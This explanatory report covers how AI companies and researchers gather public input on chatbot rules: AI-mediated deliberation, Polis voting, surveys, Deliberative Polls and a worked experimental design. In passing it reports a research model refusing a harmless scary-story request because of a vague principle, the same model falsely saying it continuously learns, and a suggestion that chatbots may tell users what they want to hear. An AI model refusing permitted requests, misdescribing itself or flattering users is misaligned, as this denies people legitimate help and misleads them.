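A show of hands adds another kind of pressure. Suppose an organizer asks ten people who favors neutrality, and four raise their hands at once. A fifth person is unsure but joins in after seeing four hands, a sixth joins after seeing five, and a seventh after seeing six. The organizer counts seven supporters, where a secret ballot might have found four. The count also depends on the order in which people respond, because if the fifth person had kept their hand down, the next two would have done the same.

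Stating a position publicly can also make people reluctant to change it, as seems to have happened with students in the Geneva experiment. A show of hands at the start of a discussion may therefore make people less willing to change their minds, while one at the end may lead undecided people to join the majority. Neither the German nor the Geneva experiment compared a show of hands with a secret ballot, so we can't tell from them how large the difference would be for AI rules. But a private ballot is so easy to run that a company doesn't need a precise estimate to prefer it.

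### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

An AI model can write a text for the group to vote on. The best-tested system is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five. The questions were about British politics, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and not about AI. Each question took about 15 minutes:

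1. Each person privately writes a short opinion with reasons.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many candidate group statements.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in an election, and shows the group the leading candidates.
4. People rank these candidates themselves, and the winner goes back to the group.
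5. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner.
6. The system drafts new candidates from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner. People rank them, then choose between the old winner and the new one.

Suppose ten of the candidate statements on euthanasia are near copies of "set out the arguments on each side". If people could vote only for their first choice, the copies might split the vote and let a less popular statement win. The Habermas Machine uses a ranking method that prevents this.

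Participants never talk to each other, only to the machine that mediates between them. As on Polis, this means nobody can question the hospice nurse.

### What the experiments found

For comparison with the AI, the researchers trained one randomly chosen member of each group to act as mediator and offered a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and the comparison covered only first drafts because the human mediators had no critique round. The AI's statements averaged 126 words and the human ones 105, but participants still endorsed the AI's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

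The critiques led to statements that participants liked better. Across three sets of groups, with 1,692 people in total, participants preferred the revised statement over the original 64% to 68% of the time. In a further test with 245 people, they preferred revisions that drew on their critiques over new statements written without them, so they were not simply favoring whichever statement came last.

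Groups also became less divided. The gap between the shares of a group agreeing and disagreeing with a proposal (20 percentage points in a 60-40 split) grew by about eight points on average. It did not grow among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions, so seeing other views was not enough. However, in an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won. The convergence may come from having a statement of common ground to react to, whoever writes it.

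Minority views kept their weight in the text. To measure this, the researchers converted opinions and statements into numbers and placed them on a line from agreement to disagreement. In divided groups, the minority averaged 29% of members. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, after minority members had a chance to object.

The participants themselves moved the other way, with the original majority growing in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. A dissenter might see their objection in the final statement even as fewer people shared it. The measure also covers only how far a text agrees or disagrees with a proposal. If a patient accepts neutrality but wants an exception for people who have already chosen an assisted death, the machine could leave out the exception and the minority's measured weight would hardly change.

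*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to win people's endorsement. It also notes that organizers could change the election's counting method to give minorities more weight. Researchers tried several methods in an earlier version of the system, from counting everyone equally to counting only the most dissatisfied person. A company that drafts rules this way therefore still chooses between closing steps like those in the example of 100 voters, but the choice is hidden in the software, so the company should publish the counting method it used.

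*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) argues that the Habermas Machine applies a fairness standard only when choosing between finished drafts. If every draft leaves out the patient's exception, voting on them cannot restore it. The paper's alternative applies a fairness standard as the model writes each piece of text, and the resulting statements fit the least satisfied participant better than those from simpler methods.

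### AI in live discussions

Later experiments have included AI models in the discussions. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three held five-minute text discussions about how to divide real donations between charities. A model facilitated some of the discussions. In the larger of the paper's two studies, which included discussions without a facilitator, the model did not significantly increase agreement, but it shifted the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points.

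Participants still preferred having the facilitator, mostly because it felt more inclusive, although neither surveys nor transcripts showed more equal participation. A company that asked only whether people liked the process would have missed the shift in where the money went. The experiment tested AI facilitation, not drafting, but the same risk applies to both.

Using AI to pass on a minority's views can also backfire. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 Koreans in groups of three senior members and one junior. In one condition, an AI system paraphrased points the junior member had submitted privately and mixed them with its own counterarguments to hide who had written them. The senior members discounted these messages because they seemed to come from a machine, and the junior members felt ignored. If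 a patient objects to a draft rule, the company may do better to quote the objection anonymously than to have a model rephrase it.

### Which views AI summaries leave out

The Habermas Machine worked with about five opinions at a time. With thousands of opinions, a company is more likely to ask a model to summarize them and write rules from the summary. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on written opinions from Americans about subjects such as tariffs, tipping and how AI had changed their lives. They trained a separate model on human ratings to score how well each summary represented each opinion.

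All 18 models represented unusual opinions less well than common ones. Across ten questions, the average gap was 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.3 points on the five-point scale the human raters used. Randomly chosen opinions showed almost no gap. For people who said their view differed from most Americans', the gap reached 0.08 on tariffs but was only about 0.02 on AI. Most of these people were not among those whose opinions the software had flagged as unusual, so a company that protects one kind of minority may miss the other.

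Some of this is unavoidable, since no summary of 1,000 opinions can include them all. A summary loses little by leaving out the respondent who used AI to help ferment kombucha. But exceptions to a rule often come from rare experiences, and a comment from four patients about crisis lines could be left out too. The scores are approximate, because the scoring model's ratings had a correlation of just 0.48 with human ratings. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may do better, though the gap was about the same size for the weakest and strongest of the 18.

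The evidence on whether the order of contributions matters is less consistent. Zhu and colleagues tested two models on up to 1,000 opinions per topic and found no consistent pattern, although other researchers have cited their work as showing that order matters. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that summaries of debates favored people who spoke early or late over those in the middle, for every model tested except GPT-5. Summarizing in stages reduced the problem. A company can easily check its own material by summarizing the contributions several times in different orders and seeing whether any points appear in some summaries but not others.

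### AI agents deliberating among themselves

A company could have AI agents debate its draft rules instead of the public. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) tested how well models deliberate, using groups of five AI agents and 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents held a discussion in 1,320 of the 1,980 runs. In the other 660, which served as a control, they answered a survey twice with no discussion.

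The agents' discussions scored about as well as human ones on giving reasons and showing respect (2.94 compared with 2.98 on a scale from 0 to 4). But the agents' opinions were much more alike. On average, two agents' survey answers were about a third as far apart as those of two people in the assemblies. People's opinions converged during deliberation, while the agents' diverged slightly.

Flechtner also measured meta-consensus. For each pair of participants, the index compares how similar their considerations are with how similar their preferences are:

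index = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two similarities)

Each similarity is a rank correlation. If two people agree closely on the considerations (0.8) but much less on what to do (0.3), the gap is 0.5 and the pair scores 0. If they agree or disagree to the same extent on both, the pair scores 1. Human assemblies raised their index by about 0.10. Agents with detailed instructions on how to deliberate raised theirs by 0.03, a gain too small to distinguish reliably from chance, and the agents' index fell on some ethically contested topics.

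Giving the agents different personas, based on real participants' answers, made their starting views more varied than humans' views but did not improve the index. That test covered only three topics and two models.

These results are a good reason not to treat a debate between AI agents as a substitute for public input. They are less relevant to the Habermas Machine, which starts from opinions that people wrote. Flechtner objects that high rankings for the machine's statements don't show that participants reasoned their way to common ground, since the AI may just have found wording that everyone could tolerate. Comparison with the control group, which read opinions but no group statement, doesn't rule this out, because that group may have converged less only because it had no such wording. Researchers could find out by asking participants for their considerations as well as their preferences,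 before and after deliberating.

### Whether people will take part

People can critique an AI's draft only if they have agreed to join the process. In a survey experiment in Germany, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch showed each respondent six tasks involved in running a deliberation and randomly attributed three to AI and three to humans. Attributing a task to AI lowered willingness to take part by 0.30 points, or about 0.15 standard deviations, and lowered the expected quality of the deliberation by about 0.22.

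The average effect is small, and people who saw great benefits in AI showed no such reluctance. Respondents particularly disliked the idea of AI summarizing contributions and combining opinions, as an AI drafter does. They were about as happy with an AI fact-checker as with a human one.

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and they still preferred them. This is compatible with the German finding, because the Germans were reacting to a description, while the British participants had already signed up and could read the statements. People may become more willing once they have tried the process, but a company has to recruit them for a consultation before then. It could also offer a version with human facilitators and drafters.

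### The case for AI assistance at scale

The main argument for using AI anyway is that good deliberation is expensive. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, note that citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, a tiny fraction of the people their decisions affect. They argue that AI could prompt people to reflect, sort and summarize thousands of contributions, and moderate many discussions at once, at little extra cost per person. All three have worked on deliberation.io, a platform of this kind.

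Their support depends on AI leaving people free to reach their own conclusions, encouraging respect between opponents, giving everyone an equal chance to be heard, and helping citizens deliberate instead of deliberating for them. They recommend having people check whatever the AI writes, offering several options instead of a single recommendation, and making AI assistance optional. They also want developers to judge these systems by the quality of the deliberation rather than by user satisfaction, which fits the results of the charity experiment.

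Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that finds agreement among statements people have written from AI that writes the statement of agreement. They think the second kind risks replacing deliberation. By that standard, the selection algorithms are safer than the Habermas Machine. But a selection algorithm can choose a statement that combines the nurse's worry about influence with the patient's wish for a straight answer only if someone has already written one.

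A company could put AI drafts and participants' own statements on the same unlabelled ballot and hold a private vote. It should then show the winning text to the people who voted against it and ask whether their main objection appears in the rule or the reasons given for it. OpenAI left out this kind of check in 2025.

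## Public input processes run for AI companies, compared

Anthropic has consulted the public through online voting on statements, OpenAI through a survey, and Meta and several other companies through Deliberative Polls. The voters produced short general principles, while people who discussed proposals in groups tended to approve practices only on certain conditions, such as telling the user. The companies also asked different people different questions in different years, so this comparison can't show that the format caused the difference.

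### Anthropic's vote on statements

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them using Polis. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the sample matched the population on age, gender, income and region. But the organizers invited only people who said they had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because earlier trials without this filter had attracted junk submissions.

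Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the list to 275, mostly by removing duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant statements. They also removed proposals that training on a constitution could not implement, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

Polis found two opinion groups. The researchers ranked statements by the Polis score for agreement across groups and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. The last statement included scored 0.723, equivalent to about 85% agreement in each group if both groups agreed with it equally. The cutoff therefore depended on the length of Anthropic's constitution, not on how much agreement a rule should need. After merging duplicates, the researchers reworded the statements as 75 instructions for training. For example, "AI should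 be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, clear answers and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it described behavior to encourage more often than behavior to avoid. One principle is to provide balanced information "that reflects all sides of a situation", which would favor a neutral answer on euthanasia.

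Some of the overlap came from the organizers, who put 21 statements on the list before anyone voted and based seven on Anthropic's constitution. At least nine of the 21 are recognizable in the final document, some merged with participants' statements, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think the starting statements made little difference, because participants added so many others. Participants could also reject the starting statements. One about respecting non-Western perspectives, which Anthropic's constitution covered in several principles, has no counterpart in the public's version, though a sample from another country might have kept it.

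Huang and colleagues found little agreement that an AI should have emotions, refuse to give advice or be an ordained minister, so those statements were also left out. The organizers' own list included one statement that an AI should put the common good first and another that it should put individual liberty first. The two opinion groups disagreed over these, so neither was included. The constitution therefore gives the model no guidance on a conflict over which the public was known to differ.

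Caputo objects that the process was still a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. The Polis score reduces this effect only for the two groups Polis identified, not for a smaller minority such as people with a terminal illness.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models performed about equally well on language and math tests. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. In another test, its answers resembled the opinions of every American political group slightly less than the other model's did, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give opinions. The lower resemblance makes sense if the Americans whose votes shaped its constitution wanted an impartial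 chatbot rather than one that shared their views.

Some principles had effects that voters probably did not intend. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused, apparently because one principle told it to choose the response that is "least scary". When they asked whether it could learn new things, it answered that it was continuously learning and improving, in line with a principle about learning from mistakes. The other model correctly answered that it did not learn from conversations. The researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences, so the results do not show how often such answers occurred. If the voters had discussed the rule about scary responses, somebody might well have asked about users who want a horror story. Huang and colleagues suggest showing future participants examples of model behavior and giving them a chance to deliberate.

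### OpenAI's survey of replies

OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English, a third of them in the United States. Participants started from examples, each ranking replies to between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree about the best answer.

OpenAI compared participants' rankings with the Model Spec by having a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the document. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If OpenAI measured agreement on pairs of replies, random rankings would have agreed half the time, so participants were much closer to the document than chance but still often disagreed with it. The reasoning model had also learned from human preference data, which may have brought its rankings closer to participants' than the document alone would have.

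Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A vote on general principles could easily miss disagreements like these, because two people who both want an objective chatbot may rank four replies about a conspiracy theory differently.

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes to the Model Spec and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked these against participants' written reasons. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but a researcher cannot read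 a million people's answers this closely.

OpenAI sorted the proposals into those that clarified existing principles and those that changed them. It was less willing to change rules near the top of the Model Spec's hierarchy, which users and developers cannot override. Its reviewers also considered whether a permissive rule might enable mass manipulation and whether the model could reliably tell what a user intended. OpenAI did not adopt proposals in two areas at that stage because they raised practical problems.

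These may be good reasons to refuse a proposal, but participants had no chance to respond to them. Someone who preferred a permissive reply might have changed their mind after hearing about the risk of manipulation, or might have suggested a safeguard. In a process with group discussion, the company can present its objections to the public before it decides.

### Deliberative Polls on chatbots and agents

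Participants in the 2023 Meta forum rated many proposals both with and without a condition attached. The table, with figures from Chang and colleagues, shows how much further their average ratings moved than those of controls on a scale from 0 to 10. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
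| Use them if the user is told | 0.05 | −0.39 | 0.90* | 0.00 |
| Use them if the user is told and can see and delete the history | 0.57* | 0.33 | 0.99* | 0.51* |
| Be as humanlike as possible without telling the user | −0.52* | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.42 |
| Be as humanlike as possible if the user is told | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.70* | −0.30 |

Support for using past conversations without telling the user fell in every country. Support for using them when the user is told and can control the history rose, though not significantly in Germany. The American results were weaker overall, with significant differences on only four proposals, not many more than the two or so expected by chance.

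One of those four also has a simpler explanation. On notice and control over the history, American participants may have started low by chance and then returned to the typical American view. They began at 6.98, compared with 7.49 for the controls, and finished at 7.50. The published changes imply that the controls finished there too. In Brazil and Spain, by contrast, participants ended well above the controls.

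The discussions strengthened participants' existing preference for conditions. Before the forum, 67% to 78% of participants in each country supported the version with notice and control, while only 34% to 45% supported using past conversations without telling anyone. The organizers had also written the conditions into the proposals, so participants did not have to come up with them.

Discussion hardly changed support for some proposals. Afterward, 73% to 78% of participants in each country wanted chatbots to offer friendly companionship but not romance, but most of them had already wanted this beforehand. The only significant difference from the controls was in Germany, where support fell relative to theirs.

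Meta and Stanford held another forum in October 2024, on AI agents, which can carry out tasks for a user as well as talk. Chang and colleagues report that nearly 900 people took part in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and that a control group of 1,033 answered the same surveys. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, participants considered 19 proposals. They wanted users to actively choose whether an agent remembers their preferences, and agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything. They were more willing to let an agent help with a personal relationship if the other person knew about it. Support fell for the claim that more proactive agents are intrusive.

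Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft then joined a forum on AI agents in November 2025. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in India and the United States took part. Participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but they were more open to those if the agent protected their privacy or had to get the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to adapt to the user's culture. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that they wanted agents to learn about that culture by asking the user, not by guessing from location or language.

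People held these views after discussion, but discussion may not have changed them. Someone who wants to approve a bank transfer before an agent makes it probably already wanted that when they signed up.

*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a separate Deliberative Poll, held in October 2025, about legislation rather than a company's rules. In it, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from a Colorado law on AI systems that make predictions and decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and healthcare. The control groups had 273 and 67 people, respectively. The Colorado comparison can detect only large effects. If the standard deviation of changes in individual ratings was 2.5 points, an effect smaller than about 0.9 points could easily be chance, and few of the effects in the 2023 Meta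 forum were that large.

### Rules built from written reasons and values

Researchers can also build a constitution from what people have written for other purposes. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) do this in *Beyond Preferences*, using a method they call Grounded Constitutional AI. A language model drafts candidate principles from people's reasons for preferring one chatbot reply to another and from their general statements about how AI should behave. Software groups similar candidates, a model summarizes each group, and the researchers keep the highest-scoring summaries. Their test constitution had ten principles, five from each source.

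One of their examples shows why raters' reasons matter. A user told a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply asked the user to rephrase this in English. A longer one named the two unfamiliar words and asked for more context. A rater preferred the longer reply, explaining that the shorter one sounded snarky and dismissive. A model trained only on the choice might instead learn that people like detail.

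Bell and colleagues compared their new constitution with one built by an older method that uses people's choices but not their reasons. Of 51 Americans who read both, 41 preferred the new constitution for their own use and 40 preferred it for governing AI across the country. The new constitution drew on general statements of values as well as people's reasons, so the comparison does not show how much the reasons contributed.

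Another 50 people rated principles from the two constitutions one at a time, without seeing either full document. They agreed with both sets about equally and rated the older method's principles as slightly fairer. People may approve of each rule and still find that the rules together leave out something important. Participants in Anthropic's 2023 process also voted on statements one at a time and never voted on the finished constitution. Bell and colleagues say that their scores do not count as public support and that the people affected should discuss and ratify any constitution before a company uses it.

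Their general statements came from PRISM, a survey of 1,500 English-speaking online workers, who each wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) uses the same answers as evidence of how much people's wishes differ. Truthfulness was the most common wish, mentioned by 49% of people, and no other value was mentioned by as many as a quarter.

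People also meant different things by truth. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted every side of a question, and others wanted unpopular claims that they thought chatbots were suppressing. A proposal that "the AI should be truthful" would have passed easily and hidden this disagreement. Of those who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not.

The answers are also relevant to the euthanasia example. Only about 19% of people mentioned whether an AI should be biased or try to influence its users, and 94% of those were against it. But this category covers more than giving an opinion on request. The median respondent spent 13 minutes on the survey of about 20 questions, so these are first thoughts. Two people coding the same answers reached only moderate agreement about which values the answers contained.

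### Whether format explains the differences

| Process | Format | Participants | Subject | Main result | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Voting on statements | 1,002 in the US | Rules for a chatbot | 75 general principles | Anthropic trained a research model |
| OpenAI survey, 2025 | Ranking replies alone | About 1,000 in 19 countries | Replies to sensitive prompts | About 80% agreement with the Model Spec | OpenAI adopted some changes |
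| Meta forum, 2023 | Deliberative Poll | 1,545 in four countries | Chatbots | Less support for practices hidden from users | Published results |
| Meta forum, 2024 | Deliberative Poll | About 900 in five countries | AI agents | Support for active user choice | Published results |
| Industry-wide forum, 2025 | Deliberative Poll | 503 in India and the US | AI agents | More openness to risky tasks with safeguards | Companies welcomed the findings |
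| National deliberation, 2025 | Deliberative Poll | 254 in the US | Laws on automated decisions | Views on a Colorado law | Input on regulation |
| Grounded Constitutional AI, 2026 | AI synthesis of written input | Existing datasets; 101 raters | Chatbot behavior | Ten principles | Academic test |
| PRISM analysis, 2026 | Open answers written alone | 1,500 in 75 countries | Chatbot behavior | Truthfulness most common; wide differences | Academic analysis |

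In the table, voting is associated with general principles and discussion with conditional permissions. Discussion may not have caused this difference, because the 2023 forum's participants chose between conditions that the organizers had written, and most favored them before they had talked to anyone.

People writing alone also attached conditions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale quote one who wanted an AI that "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked", and others who ruled out abusive language except on request. The survey had invited such answers by asking if an AI should behave differently in different contexts. Voting also allows conditions. One principle from Anthropic's vote is that the model should ask for clarification if it is unsure what the question is. The form of the results could therefore come largely from how the organizers worded their questions and rules.

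People may express different values when they react to examples than when they state principles. Bell and colleagues counted keywords in the two datasets they used. Fairness came up in 0.7% of the reasons people gave for preferring a particular reply, but in 11.5% of the general statements. Safety came up in 2.5% of the reasons and 10.7% of the statements, while directness was more common in the reasons, at 14.2% compared with 8.3%. The people and prompts differed between the datasets, and someone comparing two harmless replies has little reason to mention safety. Still, the differences give a company reason to collect both kinds of input.

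Several processes covered whether an AI should disclose that it is an AI, which is the closest they came to sharing a question. Anthropic's voters supported a rule that the model should identify itself as an AI and not deceive anyone. In the 2023 Meta forum, only 3% to 5% of participants in each country thought disclosure was unnecessary after discussing it, and participants in the 2025 forum also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. A company can be fairly confident that people want disclosure, whichever of these formats it uses.

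The processes agree less clearly on how often an AI should remind users that it is an AI. One statement behind the rule from Anthropic's vote was that the AI should "always identify itself as AI immediately". In the Meta forum, the share of Americans who wanted a reminder with every reply fell from 34% to 19%, while more came to prefer occasional reminders or a single notice at registration. Discussion may have made people think about how annoying constant reminders would be. But Anthropic's voters did not choose between frequencies, and a notice at the start of a conversation would satisfy both groups.

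The forum's control groups do not show how much the discussion contributed. Chang and colleagues report a significant difference from controls on the disclosure question in Spain and the United States, but their averages match the published percentages only if "don't know" is scored as a fifth point on the scale, after "never". With that scoring, a fall in the number of undecided people would look like a change of opinion about disclosure.

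Support for balance on contested subjects is harder to compare. Anthropic's voters endorsed it as a principle. The Meta forum's proposals were based on the premise that a chatbot would present the tradeoffs on a topic, and participants considered whose perspectives it should draw on. They preferred organizations that respected human rights, whether local or national. They did not vote on whether a chatbot should give its own view of euthanasia, so the forum's results cannot confirm or contradict Anthropic's vote.

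An experiment by Hewitt and colleagues comes closest to comparing the same questions in two formats. Chatbot conversations about proposals from the Meta forum and from political Deliberative Polls tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had. But across all the proposals, the gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls, while it widened by 0.03 points after the chatbot conversations, an increase well within chance. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more than political opponents do, though they did not test this. The chatbot users were also a different sample, and they answered about two years after the Meta forum and longer after the political polls.

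### Sponsorship and control of the agenda

Malkin and Alnemr's *Big tech driven deliberative projects* examines projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. A company that commissions a consultation can influence the result before anyone votes by choosing the subject, the participants and the wording.

For its 2023 forum, Meta chose four countries where it had many users. OpenAI picked the prompts for its survey and acknowledges that they shaped the feedback. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the companies in the 2025 forum would gather feedback on questions the AI industry was already considering. That makes the answers easier to use, but it keeps off the agenda questions the industry would prefer to avoid.

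The wording of the 2023 proposals shows how this could matter. All three versions of the proposal on past conversations said that chatbots should use them "to offer the best user experience". Participants could reject the practice, but each version named only this benefit to users and didn't mention that a company might also profit from the data.

The organizers respond mainly by pointing to outside review. An advisory committee vetted the briefing for the 2023 forum and supplied many of the experts. Academics and nonprofits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the material for the 2025 forum, and some of them answered participants' questions. Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, argued that the forum could help make agents across the industry, not just at one company, responsive to people's needs. James Fishkin, whose lab ran the forum, said that involving the public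 builds trust and helps keep AI in line with society's values.

Outside review protects well against a slanted briefing, but it protects the agenda only if the reviewers can add questions, such as whether a company should store conversations at all. The reviewers of the companies' forum were not entirely separate from it, because the Collective Intelligence Project both advised the forum and vetted its material. Involving several companies reduces the influence of any one of them, but they may share an interest in the public accepting AI agents.

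Publishing the data is another safeguard. OpenAI released its participants' responses, and Huang and colleagues released the votes and their analysis code. Critics can use these to check whether another selection rule would have produced different principles, but not to learn how participants would have answered questions they weren't asked.

Huang and colleagues warn that work like theirs, which seeks public input into a model's rules, could distract from the need for public input into how AI companies are run. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale object that the only participatory step they could find towards a more inclusive constitution involved only people in the United States. Huang and colleagues agree that their sample cannot represent the rest of the world and recommend repeating the process elsewhere.

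### Public input in the current specifications

The public input behind OpenAI's September 2025 changes to the Model Spec came from people who ranked replies individually. The deliberation OpenAI describes took place among its staff as they decided which proposals to accept.

Anthropic's account of its 2026 constitution mentions outside experts but no public vote or deliberation. The 2026 constitution gives reasons for its rules, while the public's 2023 version was a list of one-line instructions. If Anthropic wanted the public to contribute to the current constitution, it would need to collect people's reasons and exceptions as well as their votes.

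The companies in the 2025 forum have said less about what they changed. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the participants' views underscored the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which were already priorities for the company. Meta wrote in its summary that consultation helps companies understand what people expect, but did not name a rule it adopted or dropped as a result. Without a published list of changes and refusals, participants cannot tell whether the forum influenced the companies or only confirmed their plans.

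## A worked design for testing format before writing rules

Suppose a company wants public input on three rules for its chatbot. Should the chatbot give its own view on euthanasia when a user asks? Should it offer a crisis line number to everyone who mentions dying, or only to users who seem to be in danger? Should it always say it is an AI when a user sincerely asks? To find out whether people's answers depend on the format, the company can run an experiment with four arms, each a set of participants who share a format. The company and its results are invented, but most of the planning figures come from real trials.

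### The four arms

Everyone first answers the same private questions and reads the same briefing. The company then assigns each person at random to one arm:

1. Survey: people read the briefing and do nothing else.
2. Small mixed groups: 12 people discuss the three rules for two hours with a facilitator.
3. Fishbowl: 12 people meet for two hours, with four rotating inner seats.
4. Asynchronous voting: people take part online over a week, in separate conversations of 40.

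When the week is over, people in all four arms answer the same private questions again.

*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* describes group size as perhaps the most defining choice an organizer makes. The fishbowls here are the same size and length as the small groups, so a difference between those two arms should come from who may speak and when. The voters need separate conversations, and the company needs several fishbowls, because one striking contribution could sway everyone who saw it.

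The company can use people's first answers to put both sides in every small group and fishbowl, but only if it recruits enough people from each side. Li and colleagues tried to include a supporter and an opponent in every group of three. Their recruits' opinions on public broadcasting were so lopsided that 53% of the groups discussing it had no opposing views.

### How many people each arm needs

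The company has to decide how small a difference it wants to detect. Suppose it chooses 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, which could decide a close vote. If participants do not influence each other:

people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 393

The 2 appears because both arms' averages are uncertain. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance. The 0.842 gives the experiment 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists.

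But people who talk to each other do influence each other. If one group includes a hospice nurse and another doesn't, the members of each group may end up with more similar answers than strangers would. The intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho), is the share of all the variation in answers that lies between groups. Organizers multiply the sample by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (group size − 1) × ρ

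| ρ | Design effect for groups of 12 | People per arm | Groups per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 393 | – |
| 0.02 | 1.22 | 480 | 40 |
| 0.03 | 1.33 | 523 | 44 |
| 0.10 | 2.1 | 825 | 69 |

*Sample size calculations for pilot cluster-randomised controlled trial* notes that the correlation is often below 0.03 but can still greatly affect a study's power. Carman and colleagues measured values mostly below 0.02 in the US health trial, but the correlation could be higher for AI rules if people with weaker opinions follow their group more. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* (Candel and van Breukelen, 2026) recommends planning for the largest plausible value, which here would mean 69 groups in each live arm.

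Their formula for trials in which only one arm meets in groups suggests a cheaper option. Each arm adds its own part to the uncertainty of the comparison, so a large survey arm can make up for a small live one. If ρ is 0.10, the company could run 40 groups instead of 69 and still detect a difference of 0.2 from the survey arm, provided that about 1,390 people took the survey. This would not help the company compare small groups with fishbowls.

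In the voting arm, 480 people in 12 conversations are enough only if ρ is below about 0.006. It may be that low, since voters never meet, but the company should check it against the data.

The health trial was not designed to find differences this small. AHRQ's *Supporting Statement Part B* (2012), the plan for the trial, estimated that comparing the two-hour session with the online poll could detect differences as small as 0.28 to 0.33 standard deviations. For the two-meeting format and the citizens' panel, the range was 0.40 to 0.73. The agency argued that smaller effects would be trivial next to the difference in cost. That reasoning makes sense for choosing a format, but a company whose vote is nearly tied would want to know about a difference of 0.2.

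Four arms form six pairs, so three questions produce 18 comparisons, of which about one would look significant by chance. Dividing the 5% threshold by 18 would guard against this but raise the basic sample from 393 to about 735. The company could instead name a few comparisons in advance, as Li and colleagues did with three, and correct only for those.

The study can recover some precision by adjusting people's final ratings for their first ones. Figures from Goyal and colleagues for people who only answered surveys imply a correlation of roughly 0.5 between the two ratings. At that correlation, the adjustment reduces the required sample by a quarter (0.5²).

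Another way to reduce the number of participants needed is to have everyone try several formats, as Anthis and colleagues did. With three questions, each participant could use a different format for each. But someone who has just spent an hour arguing about euthanasia might approach the next survey differently, so the four separate arms are easier to interpret.

### Why a small pilot cannot settle the matter

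A pilot with four groups of 12 in each arm would be too small to detect the effect reliably. If ρ is 0.02, the difference between two arms would have a standard error of about 0.23 standard deviations, more than the 0.2 the company is looking for. The pilot would detect a true difference of 0.2 less than 15% of the time. The observed difference would have to be about 0.55 to count as significant, so if the pilot did find the effect, its estimate would be almost three times the true difference.

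Researchers have run experiments of about this size. *Expert hearings in mini-publics* compared hearing legal experts before health experts with the reverse order, with five groups and 35 people in each arm. By the same calculation, that design has 80% power to detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

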